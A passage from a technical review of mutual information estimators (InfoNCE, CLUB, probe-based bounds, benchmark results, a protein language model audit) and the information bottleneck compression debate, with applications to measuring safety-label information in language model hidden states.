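This ceiling keeps the variance low but makes the bias large when the mutual information is high. If the true value is 13.3 bits, the input information of 10,000 equally likely prompts, InfoNCE with a batch size of 64 underestimates it by at least 7.3 bits. Raising the ceiling to 13.3 bits requires a batch size of 10,000. A critic that reads the prompt and the hidden state together would then have to score 100 million pairs.

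Several later estimators offer a compromise. Poole and colleagues blend InfoNCE with NWJ, which raises the ceiling from log K to log(K/α) for a chosen α between 0 and 1, but the variance rises as α falls. Song and Ermon clip extreme scores before averaging them, which limits the variance of the average but introduces bias. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Tight Mutual Information Estimation With Contrastive Fenchel-Legendre Optimization*, train a second function alongside the critic. With the best possible pair of functions, their bound equals the true mutual information at any batch size, but a researcher with a finite sample cannot confirm that training found that pair.

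### A limit on every guaranteed lower bound

McAllester and Stratos prove that no formula can provide a large guaranteed lower bound on mutual information from a realistic number of samples.

Take any rule B that turns N independent samples of two variables into a number. Suppose that, whatever distribution the samples come from, B is no greater than the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then for every distribution and every N of at least 50, with probability at least 0.96,

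B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats

The limit is 18.8 nats (27 bits) for 1,000 samples and 47 bits for a million. A rule that regularly guaranteed 100 bits would need about 90 trillion samples. Text can easily contain this much mutual information. McAllester and Stratos used a method without guarantees to estimate that two related news articles share about 120 bits.

Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is also a guaranteed lower bound on entropy. The proof takes a distribution over an enormous number of values and constructs an imitation of it. For a chosen whole number k, the imitation keeps the kN² most likely values at their original probabilities and spreads the remaining probability evenly over another kN² values. It has only 2kN² values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²).

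The values outside the top kN² are all so rare that, by the same calculation as in the birthday paradox, N samples will probably not contain any of them twice. Without such a repeat, the real distribution and the impostor produce the same pattern of counts (how many values appear once, how many twice, and so on). The rule's answer for the impostor can't exceed the impostor's low entropy, so its answer for the real distribution must be equally low. The probability that the rule breaks the limit is at most 0.01 + 1.01/k. With k = 34 this is just under 0.04, and ln(2kN²) is 2 ln N + 4.2, which is within the theorem's limit.

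This argument covers only rules that use nothing but the pattern of counts. McAllester and Stratos hold that the pattern contains everything relevant to estimating entropy, and Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, state the restriction explicitly when they extend the theorem. McAllester and Stratos's separate proof for KL divergence does not need this restriction. It shows that even a rule that is given all of P and N samples from Q cannot guarantee that the divergence of P from Q is more than ln N.

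The theorem applies only to rules that are both distribution-free and high-confidence. "Distribution-free" means the guarantee must hold for every possible distribution. If a researcher knows that the data are Gaussian, for example, the impostor is ruled out and the limit no longer applies. "High-confidence" means the rule must almost never overshoot the true value. An estimator can fail that condition and still be close to a large true value most of the time.

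McAllester and Stratos propose estimating the mutual information between X and Z with two models. One predicts X alone, the other predicts X from Z, and the estimate is the first model's loss minus the second's. Each loss overestimates an entropy, so the difference can be too high or too low. On simulated Gaussian data, the estimate came within about 2% of the true value of 106 nats. They also found a mistake in the paper that introduced MINE, which had claimed accurate estimates from a moderate number of samples. The corrected bound on the number of samples grows exponentially.

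Estimators based on diffusion models (networks that learn to remove noise) use the other way around these limits. Foresti and colleagues analyse MINDE, which compares how well a network removes noise from X with and without access to Z. If the distributions are smooth enough, the number of samples MINDE needs grows in proportion to the dimension of X and more slowly than the mutual information. But this smoothness condition fails as Z comes closer to determining X. MINDE also never uses entirely noise-free data, and the small amount of noise that remains can hide a large part of the information. Both problems are worst for a deterministic hidden state that identifies its prompt exactly.

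Computer arithmetic adds a limit that more samples cannot remove. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ log(1 − ρ²), which rises steeply as ρ approaches 1. Foresti and colleagues calculate that a correlation within one millionth of 1, roughly the resolution of 32-bit numbers, corresponds to only 6.56 nats, or 9.5 bits. Around that point, a rounding error in ρ causes a large error in the estimate.

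Changing the measure avoids the logarithmic limit. Robertson and Koyejo show that the limit comes from the logarithm in the definition of mutual information and disappears for total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the variables' joint probabilities and those expected if the variables were independent. A modest sample can certify a total variation near its maximum of 1, but because of that maximum, the measure barely distinguishes between large amounts of information. It is 0.999 for an exact copy of a variable with a thousand equally likely values and 0.999999 for one with a million.

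### Upper bounds

A lower bound cannot show that input information is low. If the InfoNCE lower bound is 5 bits, the true value could be 5 bits or 500. An upper bound is needed, and the standard ones require knowing p(z|x), the exact probability of each representation given the prompt. Researchers know this probability if they add noise with a known distribution to the hidden state. Without noise, each prompt gives a single hidden state, and these formulas give no finite answer.

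The variational marginal bound replaces the unknown overall distribution of representations, p(z), with a model of it, q(z):

I(X;Z) ≤ E_true[log p(z|x) − log q(z)]

The variational upper bound exceeds the true mutual information by D(p(z)‖q(z)), which is large unless q closely matches the overall distribution of hidden states. *CLUB* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2020) notes that a standard Gaussian, a common choice of q, gives a large bias.

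The leave-one-out bound needs no separate model for q(z). For each pair in a batch, it uses the average of p(z|x) over the other prompts in the batch. Poole and colleagues found large bias and variance when the batch was too small, and Cheng and colleagues found that the bound was numerically unstable in training.

CLUB, the Contrastive Log-ratio Upper Bound, compares true pairs with shuffled ones:

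I(X;Z) ≤ E_true[log p(z|x)] − E_shuffled[log p(z|x)]

The proof uses the fact that p(z) is the average of p(z|x) over all prompts. By Jensen's inequality, log p(z) is therefore at least the average of log p(z|x). The formula subtracts log p(z), so replacing it with that average can only raise the result.

The CLUB bound can be valid but nearly uninformative. Suppose 1,000 equally likely prompts have hidden states all 20 noise standard deviations from one another. The input information cannot exceed the entropy of the prompts, 9.97 bits, but CLUB gives about 288 bits because its value grows with the square of the distance between hidden states.

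When p(z|x) is unknown, Cheng and colleagues train a network, q(z|x), to approximate it, and they state that the formula is then no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. The average of q(z|x) over prompts need not equal p(z), so the step that used Jensen's inequality fails. For example, a network that ignores the prompt gives the same average for true and shuffled pairs, so the estimate is zero however much information there is.

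The learned version differs from the true information by

D(shuffled pairs‖q) − D(true pairs‖q)

where q now stands for the distribution of pairs that the network implies. The estimate is an upper bound whenever the network describes true pairs at least as well as shuffled ones. Otherwise, Cheng and colleagues prove, the error is no larger than the network's own divergence from p(z|x). A researcher generally cannot check either condition, because measuring how far the network is from p(z|x) requires knowing p(z|x).

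### A two-valued label is much easier

These limits are severe for input information, which can be many bits, and mild for label information. With two labels, H(S) is at most one bit, and it bounds I(S;Z) from above without a critic or any assumption about the hidden states. Song and Ermon's minimum variance for a one-bit quantity is 1/n. InfoNCE's ceiling reaches one bit at a batch size of two, and the McAllester–Stratos limit is never low enough to matter.

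The Barber–Agakov bound also becomes practical, because the researcher knows the share of harmful prompts and therefore knows H(S). The predictor is a probe that gives a probability for each label, and the bound is

I(S;Z) ≥ H(S) − loss

The loss is the average of −log₂ q(s|z), where q(s|z) is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. The researcher must measure it on held-out prompts, which the probe did not see in training. Otherwise a probe that memorised its examples would appear to prove a full bit of mutual information.

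The sampling error in a probe's average loss is manageable. McAllester and Stratos give a margin that holds for any distribution and any fixed predictor whose loss is bounded. If the probe never assigns a label less than 1% probability, its loss on one prompt is at most 6.6 bits. The 95% margin on the average is then 0.29 bits with 1,000 held-out prompts and 0.09 bits with 10,000. If a probe's average loss is 0.30 bits on 10,000 balanced held-out prompts, the label information on prompts from that source is between 0.61 and 1 bit, allowing for sampling error.

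More prompts would narrow the margin around the loss, but not the distance between 0.70 and 1. The loss has two parts:

loss = H(S|Z) + average of D(p(s|z)‖q(s|z))

A probe's loss combines the uncertainty about the label that remains given the hidden state, which even a perfect probe could not remove, with a divergence that measures the probe's own error. A loss of 0.30 bits could therefore come from a perfect probe reading a hidden state that leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty, or from a poor probe reading a hidden state that determines the label.

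Some of the probe's error may be overconfidence. A probe that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence has a loss of 0.29 bits, which proves at least 0.71 bits of label information. If it reports 99.9% confidence with the same accuracy, its loss rises to 0.50 bits and the proved minimum falls to 0.50 bits. Recalibrating the probe recovers the difference without changing the language model.

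A more flexible probe might lower the loss further, which would raise the lower bound. If it doesn't, the information may still be there in a form the probe failed to learn, like the scrambled pair of facts in the two-model example. Where the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues holds and each prompt has one label, H(S|Z) is zero. The entire 0.30 bits is then the probe's error, and the held-out loss measures how easily that probe can learn the distinction from its training examples.

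## Tests of estimators on data with known answers

The proofs about estimators mostly concern worst cases. To measure the errors on particular kinds of data, researchers build datasets with known mutual information and compare the estimates with the true value.

### How a benchmark fixes the true value

The simplest benchmark uses two Gaussian variables with a correlation chosen to give the desired mutual information. Mutual information adds across independent pairs, so a researcher who wants 4 bits can combine ten pairs with 0.4 bits each. Each pair then needs a correlation of about 0.65.

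Gaussian data are an unusually easy test because the correlations alone determine the mutual information. Distorting each variable reversibly makes the problem harder without changing the answer. Foresti and colleagues trained networks to bend Gaussian data into moons, circles and an S-shaped ribbon. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, passed both variables through fixed networks with random weights. On ten-dimensional data, every estimator they tried gave too low a value. They suspect that the networks had erased some differences between points, which would make the benchmark's stated answer too high.

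For real images and text, researchers use same-class pairing. For example, they pick a digit at random and choose two different pictures of it. If the ten digits are equally common and every picture clearly shows which digit it is, the two pictures share log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Researchers can lower this amount with a noisy channel, which sometimes switches the class before the second picture is chosen. With two equally common classes and a 10% chance of a switch, the pair shares 0.53 bits, the same as in the earlier example of a representation that is right nine times in ten.

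A benchmark can copy some features of a language model's hidden states, such as the length of the vectors and the number of samples. Same-class pairing can even use real hidden states, by matching those of two prompts with the same label. The two states would share one bit if harmful and harmless prompts were equally common. But the known answer covers only the information in the label, so the test is no harder than classifying the prompts.

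The test also assumes that the class of every item can be identified from the item itself. Abdelaleem and colleagues used small photographs in 100 classes, where the shared information should be up to 6.6 bits, but their estimates levelled off at about 4 bits. They attribute the gap to similar-looking classes. That is plausible, but it means the true value is unknown, so the test cannot separate overlap between classes from estimator error. Prompts whose harmfulness is disputed would cause the same problem.

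### No estimator wins everywhere

Foresti and colleagues compared seven estimators. KSG and WKL use distances between neighbouring points and need no training. MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE train a critic. The other two are versions of the diffusion-based method MINDE. MINDE-C removes noise from one variable, and MINDE-J removes it from both together.

The table gives average errors in three of the tests, at true values of 1 and 10 nats (1.4 and 14.4 bits). The paper does not state the unit of these errors, but its formulas use natural logarithms. In the mixed test, one variable is continuous and the other is a rounded copy of it with a limited number of values.

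| Estimator | Gaussian, 1 nat | Gaussian, 10 nats | S-shaped, 1 nat | S-shaped, 10 nats | Mixed, 1 nat | Mixed, 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 0.01 | 3.79 | 0.26 | 6.94 | 0.02 | 6.12 |
| WKL | 0.02 | 3.01 | 0.26 | 5.64 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| MINE | 0.02 | 3.88 | 0.27 | 6.99 | 0.03 | 4.07 |
| NWJ | 0.03 | 4.59 | 0.28 | 7.07 | 0.03 | 4.70 |
| InfoNCE | 0.02 | 3.89 | 0.56 | 7.39 | 0.02 | 3.93 |
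| MINDE-C | 0.11 | 2.28 | 0.24 | 5.35 | 0.12 | 4.96 |
| MINDE-J | 0.61 | 1.94 | 0.10 | 4.95 | 1.85 | 4.49 |

On Gaussian data, MINDE-J has the largest error at 1 nat and the smallest at 10. WKL also does well on Gaussian data, but in the mixed test, which pairs a continuous variable with a discrete one, its error equals the true value, as it would if WKL always returned zero. A hidden state is continuous and a safety label is discrete, so someone who chose WKL for its Gaussian results could conclude that a model has learned nothing about harm.

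The S-shaped test matters for label information because the errors are large even at 1 nat. InfoNCE's estimate is less than half the true value after a distortion that, in theory, removes no information.

Sample size can reverse the ranking of estimators by accuracy. On 64-dimensional Gaussian data with 128 nats of true mutual information and 100,000 samples, MINDE-C estimated about 100 nats, while InfoNCE stayed at its ceiling of 6.24. On four-dimensional data with 8 nats of true mutual information and only 100 samples, MINDE-C estimated 360 nats and MINE estimated 6.2.

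The most encouraging results for label information come from same-class pairing on photographs that a trained network had reduced to short vectors. With 16 numbers per photograph, KSG was within 0.01 nats at every true value up to 2.3 nats. With 512 numbers, the three critic-based estimators were within 0.05 nats, but KSG and WKL exceeded the time limit and both versions of MINDE failed numerically. On unreduced pictures of digits, MINE missed 0.34 nats out of 1. Much of MINE's accuracy on the photographs therefore seems to come from the network that reduced them.

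### Saturation and overtraining

Most tests give critics fresh data at every training step, so the critics cannot memorise examples. Abdelaleem and colleagues also tested critics on fixed datasets. They generated ten pairs of related variables that shared 4 bits of information in total, then used random networks to map each side of the pairs to 500 dimensions.

During training, the estimate on the training data rose past 4 bits with no visible change of pace. The estimate on held-out data rose, peaked and then collapsed as the critic began to memorise. A researcher could not tell from the training curve alone when to stop.

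The paper's rule is to find the point in training where the held-out estimate peaks, then report the training estimate from that point. This is meant to avoid both training too little, which misses real structure, and training too much, which fits noise. Because the reported value comes from the training data, it is no longer a lower bound on the true value, even on average. In the paper's experiments, however, the full procedure never significantly overestimated the true value.

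They also split the data into more and more subsets, estimate the information in each, and extrapolate the trend to an unlimited sample. If the trend isn't a straight line, they report that the estimate failed. With this procedure, 256 samples were enough to recover the 4 bits almost exactly.

When the true mutual information was 8 bits, InfoNCE levelled off near 7 bits, its ceiling for a batch size of 128. SMILE, Song and Ermon's clipped version of MINE, overestimated badly once the dataset was large enough for long training. Adding noise to the critic's internal summaries of the data and penalizing how much detail they kept corrected SMILE's estimate.

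The good results depended on having only ten underlying pairs. When the researchers spread the same 4 bits over 100 pairs, the critics detected only part of the information, even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 pairs, each carrying 0.008 bits, the estimates stayed far below 4 bits. A safety label is a single yes-or-no fact, which should make estimation easier. But a straight trend does not prove an estimate is right, because a critic too simple to detect a relation can miss it at every sample size.

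### Newer estimators and text embeddings

Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) show in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE estimates are too low even when the true value is below the estimator's ceiling. If the true divergence is 2 bits, the estimate cannot exceed 1.19 bits at a batch size of 4, where the ceiling is exactly 2 bits, or 1.93 bits at a batch size of 64.

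In InfoNCE's matching task, multiplying all the (exponentiated) scores for a hidden state by the same number doesn't change the result, so training doesn't determine their absolute size. Ryu and colleagues' InfoNCE-anchor adds the possibility that nothing in the batch matches. To recognise this case, the critic has to learn how much more likely a pair is to occur as a true match than by chance. The estimate is the average logarithm of that ratio over true pairs. It isn't capped at log K, but it also isn't a guaranteed lower bound.

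They tested it on Gaussian data, pictures of digits, and film reviews that the language model BERT had converted into vectors. The true values ran from 2 to 10 bits. With a batch size of 64 and 20 runs per setting, InfoNCE-anchor followed the true values most closely on all three. A version that compared only one candidate at a time did about as well on the Gaussian data but worse on the pictures and text.

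The method estimated mutual information more accurately than ordinary InfoNCE, but it did not produce better representations when Ryu and colleagues used it to train an image model. A simple classifier on the model's representations was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 66.0% when the model was trained with ordinary InfoNCE.

*Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas*, by Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025), estimates mutual information in two steps. First, a separate network for each variable learns that variable's distribution and converts it into evenly spread ranks. Then a much simpler model, a mixture of Gaussian components, describes how the two sets of ranks depend on each other. The number of components is chosen using held-out data. The paper reports advantages on synthetic benchmarks and several kinds of real data. Its theory requires continuous variables, so it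 does not directly cover a two-valued safety label.

Another recent method, InfoBridge, trains networks to learn the drifts of two random processes, one starting from true pairs and the other from independent pairs. Its formula is exact if the networks learn the drifts perfectly. Foresti and colleagues describe the method but do not test it.

### An audit of protein language models

The test closest to a safety measurement comes from biology. In *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026) re-examined their earlier study of ESM-2, a protein language model that learns from sequences of amino acids much as a text model learns from words. They had asked whether ESM-2's deeper layers lose information about interactions among three or four mutations faster than information about single mutations and pairs.

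The data were measurements of a small protein with mutations at four sites. These give 15 possible effects: four single mutations, six pairs, four triples and one combination of all four. The researchers trained a MINE critic for each effect at each of 31 layers to estimate how much information the hidden states carried about the measured effect. They then divided the final layer's estimate by the highest estimate from any layer. This ratio averaged 0.107 lower for triples and the fourfold combination than for singles and pairs, so the model seemed to lose information about complex interactions faster.

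The contrast was −0.107 in the first run and −0.017 in a second run with the same code, data and random seeds. Other reasonable ways of forming the shuffled pairs gave contrasts from −0.011 to +0.015.

In the audit, changing the critic's random seed moved individual estimates by a standard deviation of 0.07–0.15 nats. Repeating the whole run with the same seeds moved them by 0.10–0.13 nats, with almost no average shift. One estimate went from −0.064 to +0.623. When the researchers repeated that fit on two machines with different graphics processors, one machine reproduced the first number exactly and the other reproduced the second.

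The third source was the choice of shuffled pairs, which caused a consistent bias. The original method shifted one list of data by a few places, pairing each item with a neighbour's partner. Mixing the order first raised the estimates from the same trained critics by 0.30–0.35 nats. Neighbours in the list may have been alike, which would make the shuffled pairs too similar to true ones.

Most of the contrast's instability came from dividing by the highest of 31 noisy estimates, which is often high by chance. The researchers so tried a plain difference between the average estimates for simple and complex effects. At the last layer, this difference was positive for all three seeds with SMILE (0.17 to 0.24 nats), a second clipped estimator (0.13 to 0.20) and the original MINE critic (0.14 to 0.28). The old ratio still changed sign between seeds with SMILE, so changing the statistic improved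 stability more than changing the estimator did. However, the difference compares effects at a single layer, so its stability does not support the claim about loss with depth.

InfoNCE gave −0.116, +0.041 and +0.091 for the three seeds, although it had passed the researchers' tests on strong synthetic signals. A linear regression, which always gives the same answer on the same data, predicted single-mutation effects best and the fourfold effect worst. This agrees with the stable critics' results, but the measurements of complex effects may also be noisier.

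The last test used artificial data with 4,096 and 5,120 dimensions, the widths of two other protein models. Each vector was

g × E × u + noise

where E is a random number, u is a fixed direction and g is the strength of the signal. With unit-variance E and noise, the true information is ½ ln(1 + g²), or 0.59 nats at a strength of 1.5. With 7,352 training examples, the critics' average estimates were between 0.12 and 0.17 nats, which is 20–29% of the truth. The averages were stable across seeds and rose with the strength of the signal, but most of the information was missing.

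Rahimimovassagh and colleagues then gave a critic only the component of each vector along the true direction. It recovered 98.7% of the information at 4,096 dimensions and 93.3% at 5,120, so the data contained a signal that the other critics failed to detect. Supplying the true direction removed the need to find it and also reduced the input to one number, so the test doesn't show which advantage mattered.

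### Repeatable, correctly ordered and accurate

An estimate is repeatable if another seed or run gives about the same number. Estimates are correctly ordered if larger true values get larger estimates, and accurate if they are close to the true values. The critics' estimates in the artificial test were repeatable and correctly ordered but inaccurate. WKL's zeros in the mixed test were perfectly repeatable but didn't show which true values were larger.

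A developer who wants to know which of two safety-trained models has more label information needs estimates that are repeatable and correctly ordered, though both can be too low. Measuring the size of the difference also requires the two estimates to have equal errors. A claim about one model alone, such as that it has almost no information about harm, requires an accurate estimate.

Ranking models correctly is harder than ranking datasets in a benchmark where only the strength of the signal changes, because two models can also arrange the same information differently. Foresti and colleagues tested estimators on Gaussian data with 128 nats of information, then again after stretching each coordinate so that its values were evenly spread. The true information did not change, but MINDE-C's estimate fell from about 100 nats to 50. If the two datasets had come from different models, the second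 model would have appeared to contain half as much information as the first.

A bias that adds the same amount to two estimates cancels in their difference but not in their ratio. The bias is most likely to be equal when both estimates use the same prompts, the same estimator and hidden states of similar width and layout. The shuffling bias in the protein audit moved the averages for all four kinds of effect by similar amounts, so it nearly cancels in a difference. Adding 0.33 to both 0.4 and 0.6, for example, leaves their difference at 0.2 but changes their ratio from 0.67 to 0.78.

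A bias that depends on the true value also doesn't cancel when two estimates are compared. In the artificial test, reducing the signal strength from 1.5 to 1 lowered the true information by 0.24 nats, but the critics' average estimates fell by only 0.07–0.14 nats. At the lower strength, their estimates were 10–14% of the true value. The critics ranked the two signals correctly but got both the difference and the ratio wrong. Above InfoNCE's ceiling, even the ranking is lost, because all true values there get about the same estimate.

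When comparing two models, a developer could check whether the estimator is equally biased on both by adding the same known signal to their hidden states and comparing how much of it the estimator recovers. This check matters most when comparing a base model with its safety-trained version. If every prompt has its own hidden state in both models, the true mutual information between hidden states and labels is the same for both, and any repeatable difference between the estimates comes from how easily the estimator can extract the labels from the way each model arranges its hidden states.

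## The information bottleneck dispute in small networks

Researchers who estimate mutual information in a trained network rarely know the true value, and they can disagree for years about what an estimate means. In one such dispute, they disagree about whether small neural networks compress their inputs as they learn, and whether compression is why they generalize to new data. These networks classify binary strings or images of handwritten digits, not anything related to safety. But anyone who treats a model's retaining little information about its inputs as evidence that it did not overfit its safety training relies on the same link between compression and generalization.

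### The objective and the information plane

Here X is whatever the network receives, Z is the activity of one of its layers, and S is the class label. The information bottleneck looks for the representation that solves

minimise I(X;Z) subject to I(S;Z) ≥ α

where α is the least label information that the researcher will accept. The earlier version of the objective, with a penalty β on input information, trades the two quantities off instead of fixing one of them. With α at its maximum, the ideal solution keeps everything the input reveals about the label and nothing else. If the label depends only on whether a number is odd or even, for example, the ideal representation is a single bit.

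The information plane is the chart described earlier, which plots each layer as a point, with information about the input on the horizontal axis and information about the label on the vertical axis. During training, a layer's point moves up as the layer learns to predict the label and left as it discards detail about the input. According to the theory, good learning should end near the upper left.

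### Two phases in a network with 4,096 inputs

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked a network small enough to examine completely. Its inputs were the 4,096 possible strings of 12 binary digits, all equally likely. A fixed rule with a little randomness gave each string one of two labels. The layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. All but the last used the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

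To estimate information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins, recorded which bin each neuron's output fell into for every pattern, and counted how often each combination of bins occurred. The pattern determines the bins, so the estimated information about the input equals the entropy of the binned layer, which can't exceed log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits. They repeated the experiment 50 times with different starting weights and training samples.

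Label information rose quickly during the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), called the fitting phase. Input information then fell slowly for most of the remaining epochs, called the compression phase, although the training objective did not require compression.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples. Early in training, different batches changed the weights in mostly the same way. After about 350 epochs, the differences between batches became larger than the average change, and the weights began to drift randomly. They argued that this drift removes information the network does not need to predict the label. They believed the resulting compression is "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning.

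One of their own results complicates that claim. During compression, label information mostly kept rising when they trained on 85% of the patterns, but fell significantly when they trained on only 5%. They calculated label information over all the patterns, so the fall meant the network was getting worse on patterns outside its training set. They attributed most of this overfitting to the compression phase.

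### How saturation and fixed bins produce compression

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and saw the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Measured with 100 equal bins covering the whole range of activations, input information rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. In a larger network for handwritten digits, they used an estimator that assumes added noise instead of bins, and again found that tanh layers compressed while ReLU layers did not.

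Their explanation is saturation. As a tanh neuron's weights grow, its activations move closer to −1 and 1, where many different values fall into the same bin. The weights have to grow because tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a network with small weights can compute little more than a linear function.

A single neuron can show the effect. Suppose it receives one of eight equally likely inputs: −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. It multiplies the input by a weight and applies tanh. The table shows its activations for the four positive inputs; the negative inputs give the same values with a minus sign. The first estimate uses 30 bins of equal width between −1 and 1.

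| Weight | Activations for 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 | Estimate with equal bins for the activation (bits) | Estimate with equal bins before tanh (bits) | Exact input information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050, 0.100, 0.149, 0.197 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.245, 0.462, 0.635, 0.762 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.762, 0.964, 0.995, 0.9993 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.964, 0.9993, 0.99999, 0.9999998 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 3 |

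At a weight of 0.5, all eight activations fall into different bins, so the estimate is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. At a weight of 4, the four positive activations all fall into the top bin, which runs from 0.933 to 1, and the four negative ones all fall into the bottom bin, so the estimate is 1 bit. The eight activations are still different numbers, however, and in exact arithmetic each one identifies its input.

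The rise and fall are also unrelated to performance here. If the label is the sign of the input, checking the sign of the activation classifies all eight inputs correctly at every weight in the table.

The second estimate uses different bins. It divides the input to tanh, over the range from −50 to 50, into 30 equal intervals, which makes the bins for the activation itself very narrow near −1 and 1. This estimate rises where the first one fell. Saxe and colleagues tried bins of this kind on the full tanh network, and compression disappeared from most layers. When they used the full precision of the computer's numbers, the estimate for most layers stayed at 12 bits.

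A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so its positive activations spread across more and more fixed bins as the weight grows. This is why the same procedure gave a steady rise for ReLU.

### Compression and generalisation come apart

Even if the bins measure something other than lost information, a falling estimate might still accompany good generalisation. Saxe and colleagues tested this with linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. A "teacher" network generated the data by applying fixed weights W₀ to random inputs and adding noise with variance σ². A "student" network with several layers then learned from the examples. If W is the combined effect of the student's layers, its expected squared error on new data is

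‖W₀ − W‖² + σ²

Saxe and colleagues could also calculate input information exactly by assuming a fixed amount of noise for the measurement. Input information did not fall in either a student network that generalised well or one that overfitted badly. They then trained the original tanh network on 30% of the patterns, and it still compressed despite overfitting. In the 2020 review of this literature, Geiger calls this network strongly overfitted, while Saxe and colleagues describe the overtraining as modest.

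Together, their experiments cover every combination:

| | Generalised well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Input information fell | Tanh network with the usual training set | Tanh network with 30% of the patterns |
| Input information did not fall | ReLU network; one linear student | The other linear student |

They also tested whether randomness in the training updates causes compression. They used full-batch gradient descent, which removes this randomness by using every training example at each step. Tanh networks trained this way compressed about as much as before. The shift from agreement to disagreement between batches also appeared in networks that never compressed.

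In a further experiment, a student network learned from a teacher network that ignored 70 of its 100 inputs, so to do well the student had to learn to ignore them too. The student's information about those 70 inputs grew and then fell, as the theory would suggest. But the fall came while the student was still fitting the data, and its information about the whole input, I(X;Z), showed no compression phase. A network can therefore discard irrelevant detail without this showing in I(X;Z).

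### Compression in ReLU networks

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during the public review of the critics' paper. They said the critics had estimated mutual information incorrectly and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases, according to *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021). Saxe and colleagues responded with two more estimators and still found no compression in ReLU layers.

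Noshad, Zeng and Hero (2018) did find compression, using an estimator called EDGE that they introduced in *Scalable Mutual Information Estimation using Dependence Graphs*. EDGE divides the space into cells, assigns the cells at random to a limited number of groups, and counts how often groups of inputs and groups of layer states occur together. It then combines the results for several cell sizes so that their errors largely cancel. Averaged over 20 runs, every hidden layer of the handwritten-digit network that Saxe and colleagues had used compressed to some degree, with both tanh and ReLU. A second ReLU network with different layer widths also compressed.

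Noshad and colleagues fairly object that the critics' estimator is imprecise, since it gives only an upper and a lower bound, and the upper bound was sometimes twice the lower one. But EDGE's accuracy guarantee requires a limit on how much more often any pair of values occurs than it would by chance. A deterministic layer with continuous inputs has no such limit, because the true information it carries about its input is infinite. EDGE also puts nearby points in the same cell, so its estimate can fall when points move closer together, just as a binned estimate can.

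Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found a weakness in how the critics had binned ReLU activations. The largest activation in a ReLU network can differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs. If a single range covers them all, every activation in a layer with small values may fall into the lowest bin, so fixed bins can hide compression as well as create the appearance of it.

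They instead chose new bins for each layer and epoch so that every bin contained the same number of distinct activation values. In the eight-input example, these bins would give the same estimate at every weight because tanh preserves the order of the activations. Compression that still appears with this method must have another cause, such as several neurons coming to respond in the same way.

Chelombiev and colleagues trained ReLU networks from 50 sets of starting weights and saw no single pattern. Some networks compressed first and then fitted, some only fitted, and in others the hidden layers barely changed. On average, the changes mostly cancelled out. Networks using several other functions that do not saturate on both sides, including ELU and Swish, did compress on average. So the defenders were right that saturation isn't the only route to compression.

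The same experiments gave less support to the claim about generalisation. Compression correlated significantly with test accuracy in the output layer but not in the hidden layers. Geiger's explanation for the output-layer correlation is that this layer holds the network's confidence in each class, so its outputs take fewer distinct patterns as the network becomes more confident.

A penalty on large weights made ReLU networks compress strongly, and their test accuracy kept improving without overfitting. Chelombiev and colleagues suggest that compression may be how these networks avoid overfitting. But the penalty could have caused the compression and prevented overfitting separately, since smaller weights tend to bring activations closer together.

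### Compression as clustering

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) answered the question meaningfully by using the noisy networks described earlier, where Gaussian noise on every hidden neuron keeps information about the input finite. The noise is present in both training and use, so when two states are too close to tell apart, later layers actually lose the difference between them.

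Estimating the information still took a lot of computation. In one experiment, their theorem called for four billion samples to estimate it to within about 0.8 nats. They used four million, after checking that more samples did not change the result.

With noise added, the original tanh network reached 97% accuracy on test data and compressed. In plots of its three-neuron layer, the states for different inputs first spread out, and information about the input rose. Around epoch 80 the states began to gather into clusters, mostly of inputs with the same label, and the information fell. It fell because input information in such a network is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups that can be told apart despite the noise. For example, if 4,096 separate states gathered into two tight clusters, the information would fall from 12 bits to about 1.

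Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the same network with a constraint that keeps each layer's weight vectors close to unit length and at right angles to one another. Most neurons no longer saturated, tight clusters did not form, and compression almost vanished. Accuracy was 98%. The test loss also no longer rose late in training, whereas in the unconstrained network it had risen from about epoch 3,200 while two layers were still compressing. The one-point difference in accuracy is weak evidence, but the test loss is hard to reconcile with the idea that compression prevents overfitting.

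Clustering did not require saturation. A linear version of the network compressed as its states merged into groups, and so did a two-neuron example with leaky ReLU, which has no flat region. With a lot of noise, clusters still formed, but compression was very mild because the noise had already blurred the states within each cluster.

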